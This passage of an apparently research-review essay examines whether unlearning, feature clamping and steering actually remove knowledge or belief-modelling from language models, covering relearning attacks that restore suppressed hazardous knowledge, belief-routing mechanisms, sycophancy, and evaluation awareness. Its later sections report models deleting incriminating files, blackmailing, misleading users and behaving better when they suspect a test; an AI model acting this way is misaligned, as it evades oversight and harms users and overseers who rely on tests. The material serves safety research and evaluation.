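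A linear probe is less able than a nonlinear one to compute the concept itself, but its failure is weaker evidence that the concept is gone. In the previous section's toy network, a linear probe performed close to chance, while a probe built from decision trees still detected the suppressed feature. A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on a given amount of data, could not find the concept at that layer.

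### Putting the features back

Jang and colleagues tested for suppression by restoring features and checking whether the old answers returned. They used an image classifier pretrained on a large general image collection and then trained on one of two smaller datasets with ten classes each. They applied 12 unlearning methods to one class from each dataset, birds in one and petrol pumps in the other.

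An SAE supplied 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to petrol pumps. Zeroing these features lowered accuracy on the class in question by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point, so the selection was good. The researchers then ran each picture through both the original and the unlearned model and set every selected feature to

f′ = f_unlearned + α (f_original − f_unlearned)

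With α = 1, this copies the original activation, but they used α = 10, which overshoots it. A feature with an activation of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one would be set to 15.5.

The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for five of the methods, with the best restored result from the three layers tested.

| Unlearning method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Pumps, unlearned | Pumps, restored |
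|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| Retraining without the class | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress the class without deleting it. The most surprising result is that the class could be recovered almost completely even after retraining, which repeats the second stage of training without any pictures of the class. They attribute this to general features that the classifier learned in the first stage and kept.

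The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, because the restoration inserts bird features computed by the original model, at up to ten times their normal strength. If the answer "bird" returns, the later layers can still use those features, but the unlearned model may no longer be able to produce them from a picture. If the answer does not return, the unlearned model may still have the features, but unlearning may have changed the later layers so that they no longer respond to them. This is one possible explanation of EU-K's zeros.

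To test what is left after a feature penalty such as CRISP's, researchers could copy the original model's belief features into the penalised model at normal strength and see whether it again predicts that Tom will look in the bowl. If it did, the layers that turn a represented belief into a prediction would have survived the penalty. Probing the penalised model without restoring the features would then help to show whether it still represents the belief. For a clamp, the restoration test is trivial, since switching the clamp off restores everything.

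### Retraining the model briefly

In a third test, researchers split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, make the model forget both, and then retrain it on one. If its accuracy on the other recovers, the retraining can hardly have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The last column below shows the share of the lost accuracy that retraining restored.

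| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of certain layers to point away from their original directions. CIR and MCU are additions meant to make unlearning last. RMU's result suggests that most of the knowledge it appeared to remove was still there. Recovery was smaller on biology, where the score rose from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% originally.

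To explain why recovery is so easy, Xiao and colleagues examined the directions in which the model's internal states vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variance, and standard unlearning mainly changes the states along these. Retraining then reverses the same changes first. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change along direction k that retraining undoes is approximately

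1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose cσ_k²T is 3 for a dominant direction. Retraining then reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

MCU therefore removes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss, and CIR removes them from the updates to the weights. Combining them produced the most resistant model in the table, and its MMLU score, a measure of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. MCU alone made little difference to RMU, which still recovered to 53.9%. Feature penalties may be vulnerable to retraining for the same reason. SAE training rewards capturing large components of the state, so the penalised features may lie mostly along directions that retraining restores quickly. Suslik and colleagues found that brief retraining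 undid more than half of CRISP's effect, which fits this explanation but does not establish the cause.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the hidden knowledge in individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. Deleting a fact should weaken the influence of neurons that raise this probability. After standard unlearning of facts about celebrities, however, most of the change came from neurons that had begun to lower the probability, while much of the original positive influence remained. The researchers then developed SSIUU, a training method that penalises growth in this negative influence.

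Researchers retrained the unlearned models on 10% of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts, on which they had scored zero before retraining. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose to 53% when the facts had been unlearned with RMU, 68% with gradient ascent (which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely), and only 15% with SSIUU.

Training on 1,000 unrelated instructions also raised the scores, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that harmless training can bring knowledge back. Most of these results are weak evidence, because a model that had lost the facts but resumed guessing would also rise from zero to about 33% on this benchmark. Of the 14 combinations of model and method, only gradient ascent on a Qwen model, at 64%, scored far above that.

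A failed attempt at retraining is also limited evidence, because a longer run or different data might succeed. Mind-modelling is harder to test this way than knowledge about a virus, where learning one fact does not teach a model another. It is a skill, so practice on stories about misplaced keys could teach a model to handle misplaced letters even if none of the skill was left. Researchers would have to retrain the model on one kind of mind-modelling, such as false beliefs, and test it on a distant one, such as irony. They would also need to compare how quickly the skill returns with how quickly a model without the skill learns it, and it would be hard to obtain such a model without also making it worse at language.

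### Retraining a model that has a clamp

An inference-time clamp leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a retraining test instead measures whether the clamp keeps working as the model changes. Muhamed and colleagues ran this test on Dynamic SAE Guardrails, their gated clamp. They assumed an attacker who can train the model through a company's interface but cannot access the weights or turn off the guardrail.

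They trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes on the WMDP-Bio test questions themselves. This is a severe attack, but it means a rising score could reflect new learning as well as recovered knowledge. A model treated with RMU improved rapidly and eventually did better than an untreated model given the same training. When the guardrail was added only after training, the untreated model's score rose slowly with more passes. Combining RMU with the guardrail kept accuracy near chance throughout.

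When the guardrail was on during training but off during the test, accuracy fell to chance at once, stayed there for about six passes, and then gradually recovered. Keeping it on during the test as well extended the protection to the seventh pass. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the model had to develop new ways of processing the questions because the clamp blocked the existing ones. Training with the guardrail on moderately reduced the models' general knowledge, whereas adding it only after training had little effect.

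Six passes over 1,273 questions come to about 7,600 training examples, and a company adapting a chatbot for customer service could easily use more.

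## Causal studies of how language models represent beliefs

Researchers who try to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology know roughly what to look for, because the subject has its own vocabulary and facts. It is less clear that a language model has anything comparable for beliefs. It might represent what a character believes in a dedicated part of its internal state. Or it might use the same machinery that tracks objects and schedules, in which case clamping could not suppress belief modelling without affecting those other abilities. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the model's internal state and observe how its answers change, because seeing which features are active during a story is not enough.

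### Reading and steering a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a model represents a character's belief separately from the truth. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained two kinds of probe on the small model Mistral-7B. One predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor would think it was true. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

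Probes identified the truth from many heads, with up to 97.8% accuracy. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers reached up to 78.3%.

To find out whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered 16 of the most informative heads in chosen directions while the model answered questions. Without steering, the model got 33% of the false-belief questions right. Steering along the direction for "the character believes this" made almost no difference. Steering along the direction for "the character believes this and it is false" raised the score to 66%, but lowered accuracy on stories in which the character is not mistaken from 95% to 85%. The MMLU score hardly changed, going from 57.5% to 57.7%.

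So the effective direction represented a conflict between belief and reality rather than belief alone. The stable MMLU score is encouraging, but the experiment strengthened the model's use of beliefs, and weakening that use could have different side effects.

### The lookback mechanism

Probes can read a belief without revealing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers in four steps:

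1. While processing the story, it labels each person, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It copies the labels of the person and the object to the token for the drink, so "coffee" now carries the labels of Carla and the cup.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels reach the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and brings back its label, "second drink".
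4. A further lookup uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback. To check the last two steps, they ran the model on another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied the state of the prompt's last token from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the state at those layers contains only the label "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

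The model uses another lookback to account for what a character can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model can also answer questions about what Bob believes the cup contains. It gives the sentence about visibility its own label, then uses that label when processing the question to retrieve information about the person Bob was watching. That information is probably Carla's label, but stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

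In this account, when the model is asked what Bob thinks, it looks up what Bob saw, so it does not need to store "Bob believes the cup contains coffee" while it processes the story. An SAE applied to the model's activations on the words of the story might therefore contain features for order and for visibility but none for Bob's belief. Clamping the order features would be a poor way to stop the model from modelling minds, because it also needs them to say which drink is in which container.

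### A shared slot and two routers

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han looked for the point at which a model separates a belief from a fact. They gave versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

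Their main tool is a swap between two runs of the model. A training procedure searches for a small subspace, a set of a few directions in the model's state, that controls the answer. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the swap is

h′ = h + R Rᵀ (h_other − h)

where h is the state in the current run and h_other is the state in the other run. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in the current run and red in the other. If the swap changes the model's answer about Anna from blue to red, the subspace controls the colour.

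Steele and colleagues trained one such subspace on questions about beliefs and tested it on questions about facts. It changed the factual answers 89% to 95% as effectively as the answers it was trained on. Transfer from facts to beliefs was similar, at 85% in OLMo-2. The researchers call this subspace a value slot, because it holds "blue" or "red" without determining whether the colour is somebody's belief or the truth. The result held at five layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and also when they replaced colours with materials.

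The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. For example, Carol should believe the cup is blue if she saw Anna paint it blue but did not see Ben paint it red. In the base models, which have no chat training, a subspace trained on stated beliefs controlled inferred ones well, and vice versa. The two kinds of belief differ in how they reach the slot. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, but adding a sentence about visibility to a stated belief almost never changed the answer.

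If the slot does not distinguish beliefs from facts, the model must do so elsewhere. Steele and colleagues found the distinction at the last token of the question. In their example, the cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, and the model normally completes "The cup is" with "red". They took a separate text in which somebody believes that a different object has a third colour, say green, and copied a small part of its final state into the question. The answer changed to blue, whereas it would have changed to green if the copied part had carried a colour. This happened in every case and in every model tested, and a similar operation switched answers from the belief to the fact.

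The researchers call the responsible subspaces routers. The belief router and the reality router are nearly perpendicular. Their most similar directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to 0.28, and each router had at most 28% of its usual effect when used in place of the other.

One more experiment comes closer to clamping, because it removes part of the state and inserts nothing from another run. The researchers deleted a router from the state while the model was answering:

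h′ = h − R Rᵀ h

| Model and question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, beliefs | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, facts | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, beliefs | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts | 77% | 2% |

Deleting the router that matches the question shifted the answers towards the other colour in each row, so a model without its belief router tended to say that Anna thinks the cup is red. Deleting the router that does not match the question, or a random subspace of the same size, had little effect.

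### What an engineer could clamp

Steele and colleagues swapped the contents of the value slot but did not suppress it. Their results still make it a bad target for suppression, because the same subspace controls what the model says about Anna's belief and about the cup itself, and suppressing it would probably damage both.

The belief router is a more promising target. Deleting it made the models fail questions about beliefs but left them able to report facts, which is what a ban on mind-modelling is meant to achieve. But the slot would still contain Anna's belief about the colour, and another part of the model might use it. The experiments tested only whether the models could report what somebody thinks, not whether they could predict what that person will do. A model that could no longer complete "Tom thinks the keys are in the" might still predict that Tom will walk to the bowl.

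A model may also have more than one router. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used a separate router for beliefs about another person's beliefs, though Steele and colleagues treat this result as preliminary. Clamping the ordinary belief router could therefore leave the model able to work out what Ben thinks Anna thinks, which is useful for deception.

The router may be too broad as well as too narrow. Steele and colleagues report that their companion paper found the same slot and a shared router for other situations that differ from present reality, including fiction, counterfactuals and pictures. If so, suppressing the router might also make the model worse at saying what colour the cup is in a painting, or what colour it would have been if Ben had not repainted it.

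A training procedure found the routers by searching for subspaces that control the answer, and nobody has shown that an SAE's dictionary contains matching features. Because of splitting and absorption, the relevant directions might be spread over many features, and some could lie in the reconstruction error. An engineer could test this by clamping the SAE features most similar to a router and comparing the damage with the damage from deleting the whole router.

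Searching for features with belief-related labels could easily turn up the wrong ones to clamp. In a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether each word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. The value slot at those same words did not encode this difference. An SAE might therefore have a feature that is active on "blue" only when blue is somebody's belief, and clamping it might not change any of the model's answers.

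These results come from short sentences built from a few templates, mostly with answers drawn from four colours. The causal experiments covered models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. One control failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief router's signal to a question that was already about a belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not just detect one verb, but the researchers tested this in only one model.

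### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, tested whether a model relies on the same parts to process false beliefs and other outdated information, such as the old bus schedule in the first section. It compared stories about a person with a false belief to stories about a photograph that no longer matches the scene.

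In a chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track the difference between an earlier representation and the current state of the world. These heads influenced the model's answers in stories about false beliefs and also in stories about outdated photographs, even though a photograph has no mind. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for noticing that a representation is out of date.

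This evidence comes from one model and one family of tasks, but it fits what Steele and colleagues report about pictures and fiction. If the conclusion is right, disabling these heads could make a model fail the story of Tom's keys, but the model would probably also misread old schedules, maps and photographs. A model that writes code could also confuse a stored copy of a file with its current version.

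### Evidence for separate social machinery

Other researchers have found more separation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues examined 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, based on the networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain.

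Each task consists of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. The researchers gave every neuron a score for each task:

score = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

Here z is the neuron's activation on each version of the question, and g measures how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between winning and losing and influences the answer. For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations during other tasks with those from the alternative question, and measured how much accuracy fell.

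| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Intervening on social neurons impaired performance on other social tasks about four times as much as on non-social tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The corresponding difference was significant for each of the other three groups. Neurons important for different social tasks overlapped more with one another than with neurons for other kinds of reasoning, a statistically significant difference.

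Replacing activations with those from the alternative question pushes the model towards a wrong answer, so it is a harsher intervention than clamping them to zero. Han and colleagues also tried zeroing in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, where zeroing the social neurons lowered scores by only 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points elsewhere. Targeting more neurons does more damage but is less selective. When the researchers raised the share of neurons targeted in this model from 0.1% to 5%, the average loss across all four groups rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points on tasks of the same kind and from 2.0 to 16.6 points on other tasks.

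The study would have left false beliefs largely untested even if its result had been clean. Only one of its nine social tasks concerns beliefs, while three concern emotions, two concern social norms and two concern relationships. In the belief task's example, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle inside, and the model must answer whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali is not mistaken, so the model can answer from the candle's location alone. The study therefore suggests that social reasoning has partly separate neurons, but it cannot show that there are separate neurons for representing a mistaken belief.

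Han and colleagues' result is also compatible with the finding by Tsvilodub and colleagues that theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning are closely integrated, because their language tasks test grammar, word forms and word meanings, not irony or hints. Clamping social neurons might leave a model's grammar intact but make it take every remark literally.

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, the study of sparse theory-of-mind weights mentioned in the first section, tried to make its intervention selective. The researchers estimated how much each weight affected a model's performance on false-belief stories. They selected the weights with the largest estimated effects, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining selected weights with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Making the same kind of change to randomly chosen weights had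 no effect.

The effects of altering the weights were much less specific than the selection of those weights. The test includes two false-belief tasks and six controls in which the character is not mistaken. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 30 points on each false-belief task and by an average of 21 points on the controls. In a chat version of Llama-3-8B, accuracy on one of the false-belief tasks rose from 87.5% to 96%, while the average over all eight tasks fell from 60.8% to 51.7%. Most models also did worse on MMLU and at repeating a text word for word. The reported results for each model use the number of altered weights that lowered its theory-of-mind score most, so a typical change would probably have a smaller effect.

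The broad damage fits the explanation that these changes disturb how a model encodes word positions. The exception, Jamba-1.5-Mini, also fits this explanation, because it does not use the same method of encoding them. In that model, the researchers found no set of weights that substantially reduced theory-of-mind performance when altered.

CoSToM, the method Li and colleagues used to improve negotiation and persuasion, suggests a different location for social information. They took the internal state of one copy of a model as it processed a conversation, inserted it into a second copy, and asked the second copy what the speakers believed, wanted and intended. The second copy answered most accurately when given states from the early layers. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy about one negotiator's desires was 40.8% with the state from layer 2 and 2.4% with that from layer 24.

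Li and colleagues conclude that early layers encode most of this information. But the test also depends on whether the second copy can interpret the inserted state, and a late layer may contain the same information in a form the second copy cannot use. The attention heads that Zhu and colleagues found were in the middle layers, and the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B continued until layer 56 of 80. Clamping only early layers because of the CoSToM result could therefore miss the layers where the model uses a belief.

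Li and colleagues call their intervention steering, but it trains small additions to the weights of the early layers. Training raised the accuracy at layer 24 from 2.4% to 51.5%. In negotiations, another language model rated Llama-3-8B's reasoning about its partner on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating rose from 0.08 to 0.50, but only to 0.25 when Li and colleagues trained a larger set of layers. Training a few layers was therefore enough to improve social behaviour, though that behaviour may still depend on many other layers. The main results cover only social dialogue, so they provide little evidence about selectivity.

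### What success on a false-belief test shows

Enforcing a ban on mind-modelling requires a test for it, but researchers disagree about what the usual tests measure, a dispute that Steele and colleagues review. Michal Kosinski found that GPT models solve standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. Tomer Ullman replied that the models failed after small changes to the stories that would not change a person's answer. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other tests, and both critics think the models were relying on shortcuts. More recently, Sean Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones are more sensitive to what a character could know.

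Language models can score very high on belief questions by using shortcuts. Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one person thinks another person believes. The model got 94% right when the text mentioned only one colour, which it could copy, but 28% when the text mentioned both the believed colour and the true one. A chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 88% on questions about an object's properties but only 57% to 65% on stories about an object that somebody had moved. Its answers about the moved object depended mainly on the order in which the story mentioned the two places.

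If a model passes a test by using a shortcut, clamping a feature can lower its score by disabling the shortcut while leaving any real mind-modelling intact. The steering, swapping and deletion experiments are better evidence than scores alone because they show that some models carry information about who saw what and use it to answer. They do not show that models use the same mechanism in other tasks, such as persuading someone to buy a violin.

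The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model answers questions about beliefs well but makes little use of the answers. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model correctly answers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, then offers water in the negotiation itself. Because either mismatch is possible, someone who wants to prevent manipulation would have to measure what a clamp does to conversations like this.

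A low score is also inconclusive. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got only 9% of the questions about beliefs about beliefs right, while the chat version got 94%. But the base version got all of them right when Steele and colleagues gave it a prompt that led it through the reasoning one person at a time. A clamp that lowered the chat version's score to 9% might likewise leave it able to answer the same questions in smaller steps.

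## Experiments that steer socially relevant features

Steele and colleagues found their belief router using short sentences about coloured cups, and nobody has shown how deleting it would affect a conversation. Other researchers have altered simpler social information in ordinary chat models, such as whether the model is speaking to somebody or being tested. This is much less than a representation of what people believe and want, but the experiments measure how the model then treats its users, so they are the closest existing approximation to stopping a model from modelling minds.

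### Recognising an addressee

*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) studies addressivity, the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for being directed at someone. A model's answer to a user has an addressee, but its continuation of a passage of text does not. Chat training rewards a model for satisfying whoever it is answering. The researchers suspected that this training ties recognizing an addressee to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

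They looked for SAE features connected with three cues. The first is the chat format itself. Another is the instruction, which might be "Respond to what the user says" or "Continue the following text". The last is the pronoun, since "I think the answer is B" attributes an opinion to the user and "My friend thinks the answer is B" does not. For each cue they built pairs of inputs with the same content, drawn from 2,000 dialogues and questions, and recorded the features while the model responded. If z_j is the average activation of feature j over a response, the score of the feature is

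Δ_j = (mean of z_j with the cue) − (mean of z_j without the cue)

The highest-scoring feature represents the presence of an addressee, and the lowest-scoring feature represents the absence of one. When the researchers reworded the instruction and pronoun cues and repeated the search, the same features ranked highest every time. These features are therefore less likely to respond only to particular words, as most of the supposed reasoning features did.

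Sun and colleagues then steered the models at every token. To steer away from an addressee, they added the direction of the "absence" feature instead of lowering the "presence" feature as a clamp would, so the "presence" feature's contribution stayed in the state.

The table shows the effect of steering two chat models away from an addressee with the instruction cue. The random column gives the average result of adding random features at the same layer and strength, on 100 examples per test.

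| Model and measure | Unsteered | Steered away | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, dropping a right answer | 75.5% | 73.5% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, validating the user | 50.2 | 41.2 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, accepting the user's framing | 24.3 | 14.4 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, dropping a right answer | 72.1% | 67.0% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, validating the user | 50.0 | 25.4 | 46 |
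| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accepting the user's framing | 35.8 | 21.6 | 27 |

The first measure is how often each model abandoned a correct exam answer for a wrong one after the user wrote "I don't think that's right." The other two use posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and cover only cases where the forum decided they had. Both are scored in percentage points above human respondents. Unsteered Gemma accepted the poster's framing of the dispute 24.3 points more often than people did, and steered Gemma 14.4 points more often.

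Some of that improvement is probably unrelated to addressees, because random features lowered the same score to about 17. The evidence is better for Llama's validation score, which fell by about 25 points with the chosen feature and 4 with random ones. Steering towards an addressee raised Gemma's framing score to 36.6, while random features at the same strength lowered it, which also supports the researchers' explanation.

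Steering did little to stop Gemma from abandoning correct exam answers. Even after steering, it gave up nearly three quarters of them when a user objected without offering any argument.

In the corresponding base models, which have had no chat training, steering had a statistically significant effect in the intended direction in only 4 of 64 comparisons, compared with 112 of 120 for the chat models. The base models mostly received weaker steering, which could explain part of the gap. For a fairer comparison, the same feature, taken from the base model, was applied to both versions of Gemma. Steering towards an addressee then increased the share of Reddit posters excused by 0.5 percentage points in the base model and 7.8 in the chat model.

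### Deleting the directions and zeroing a feature

Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour. To find out whether the models use these directions to recognise an addressee, Sun and colleagues projected them out of the weights. If d is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced every matrix W that writes into the model's state with

W′ = W − d dᵀ W

After this change, no layer can add anything along d, so the edit is broader than a clamp. It made the model incoherent in a few cases, which the researchers excluded when choosing layers.

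The edited models read transcripts of online chats among four people and were asked whom the next message was addressed to. Accuracy fell in most cases, in both base and chat models. The directions therefore help the models recognise an addressee, and this ability exists before chat training.

But the researchers removed only one direction at a time. The directions were nearly at right angles to each other, so deleting one leaves the others almost unchanged. The exceptions were one feature that served two cues in Llama and a pair of opposite directions in Gemma. Clamping a single "addressee" feature would have the same weakness, even though the concept of an addressee is far simpler than belief.

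Sun and colleagues tested the edited models on recognising addressees and the steered models on sycophancy, so they did not establish how much recognition the steered models had lost. Indirect evidence suggests that they lost little. With the steering in the table, Gemma scored 49.5 on a test of following instructions, compared with 49.0 before, and its scores for conversation and general knowledge hardly changed. The steering seems to have had few side effects, but a model that no longer recognised an addressee would presumably continue the user's text instead of answering it, and so score worse at following instructions. The steering reduced some of the flattery that follows from having an addressee, but probably did not remove the recognition itself.

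One of their experiments did use a clamp, setting an addressee feature to zero and measuring a later feature that is more active when the model gives sycophantic answers. In Gemma's chat version, the clamp lowered the later feature's activation by 74% on the Reddit posts but raised it by 11% on exam questions. In Llama's chat version, it lowered the activation by 98% or more on both. The experiment did not measure whether the answers themselves became less sycophantic. The Gemma result shows that a clamp tested on one kind of conversation may not work the same way in others.

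Banning a particular addressee would not help either. Chat formats usually label the person as "user", so Sun and colleagues trained two Gemma base models with the label "John" instead. When they replaced John with five names from different cultures, the models were about as sycophantic as before. The larger model dropped 55% of its correct answers when John objected and 54% when somebody else did.

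### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It is closer to mind-modelling than addressivity is, because it concerns who is testing the model and why. Developers worry that a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. One way to check is to suppress that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

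Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such a check. The researchers chose ten SAE features they had some reason to connect with evaluation awareness. They also made four simpler directions by subtracting the model's state on one prompt from its state on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They steered against each of the 14 directions separately, at every token.

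The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in over 80% of them that the situation looked like a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions made such remarks significantly rarer. Misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% with the most effective directions, but with most directions it was zero or between 1% and 5%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

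The effect of steering varied between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and steering raised its rate of misbehaviour in them from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and no intervention led it to misbehave.

A rise in misbehaviour does not prove that the model had stopped believing it was being tested. In one scenario, the steered model went through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing it, which is unusual even for models that misbehave without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have led the model to take every available action without much thought, or may have weakened its reasoning. In another case, the model acknowledged that using some private data would break the rules and used it anyway.

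The ten features' labels included fake or suspicious content, fantasy, machine-generated text, and living in a simulation or dream, but none plainly meant "I am being tested". The model may not have a single feature for an evaluator's presence, or the search may have missed it. Either way, suppressing the listed features would suppress part of the model's ability to recognise fiction and fakes. Steele and colleagues found that beliefs share a router with fiction and pictures, which suggests the same difficulty.

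Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.5 with partly different directions and tests, and the effects were weaker. Steering usually made the model mention tests less often and misbehave slightly more in long simulated conversations, but random features had similar but smaller effects. Misbehaviour did not change in two of the three tests where the model worked as an agent. In the third, a blackmail scenario, some directions increased it slightly and random features did not.

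The effects on how the model treated people were mixed. In one test, a developer had instructed the model to mislead a user subtly. Steering against several of the directions made the model less likely to tell the user about this, although it still did not give harmful advice. Several directions also made it push back less firmly against users convinced of something impossible. Others improved its behaviour, and random features sometimes caused changes of the same size. Steering had no significant effect on questions about practical biology.

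Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness influences Opus 4.5 less than it did Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi summarises the corresponding test of the next model as showing that it misbehaves less when it thinks it is being evaluated. A ban on mind-modelling would remove this influence along with the unwanted ones. Sun and colleagues made models less sycophantic by steering away from an addressee, but some of Anthropic's interventions against the idea of an evaluator had the opposite effect, so a ban that covered both might not improve how a model treats users.

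### What a model writes and what it represents

A model may mention being tested less often without being less aware of it. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model can often distinguish a test from real use without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined this gap between awareness and what models say in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

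They found a direction for each layer without an SAE, by averaging the differences between the model's states on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. To test the directions, they compared real conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark. In the best layer of every model, the direction separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, which is better than guessing (0.5) but far from perfect. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, which may account for some of the separation.

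The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model graded 3,000 answers from each of them for signs of evaluation awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of the answers got a 0. Inputs with the most test-like internal representations were barely more likely than others to produce a remark about testing. The rank correlation between this internal score and the answer's grade did not exceed 0.19 in any layer, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with the grades at least as well.

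Adding the direction still changed what the models wrote. In the four models Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing the state towards "evaluator" raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5. Pushing it towards "real user" did not reliably lower the grade, which was already close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can produce talk of testing, but it could not show whether suppressing it removes awareness. Strong steering also made Qwen3-32B return empty answers at some layers and strengths.

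Checkpoints of the Olmo models show that the distinction was already present in the base models, became clearer during the first stage of chat training, and then stayed nearly the same. The models could also recognize an addressee before chat training. A developer who wanted a model without either ability would probably have to change the original training on text or keep suppressing it afterwards.

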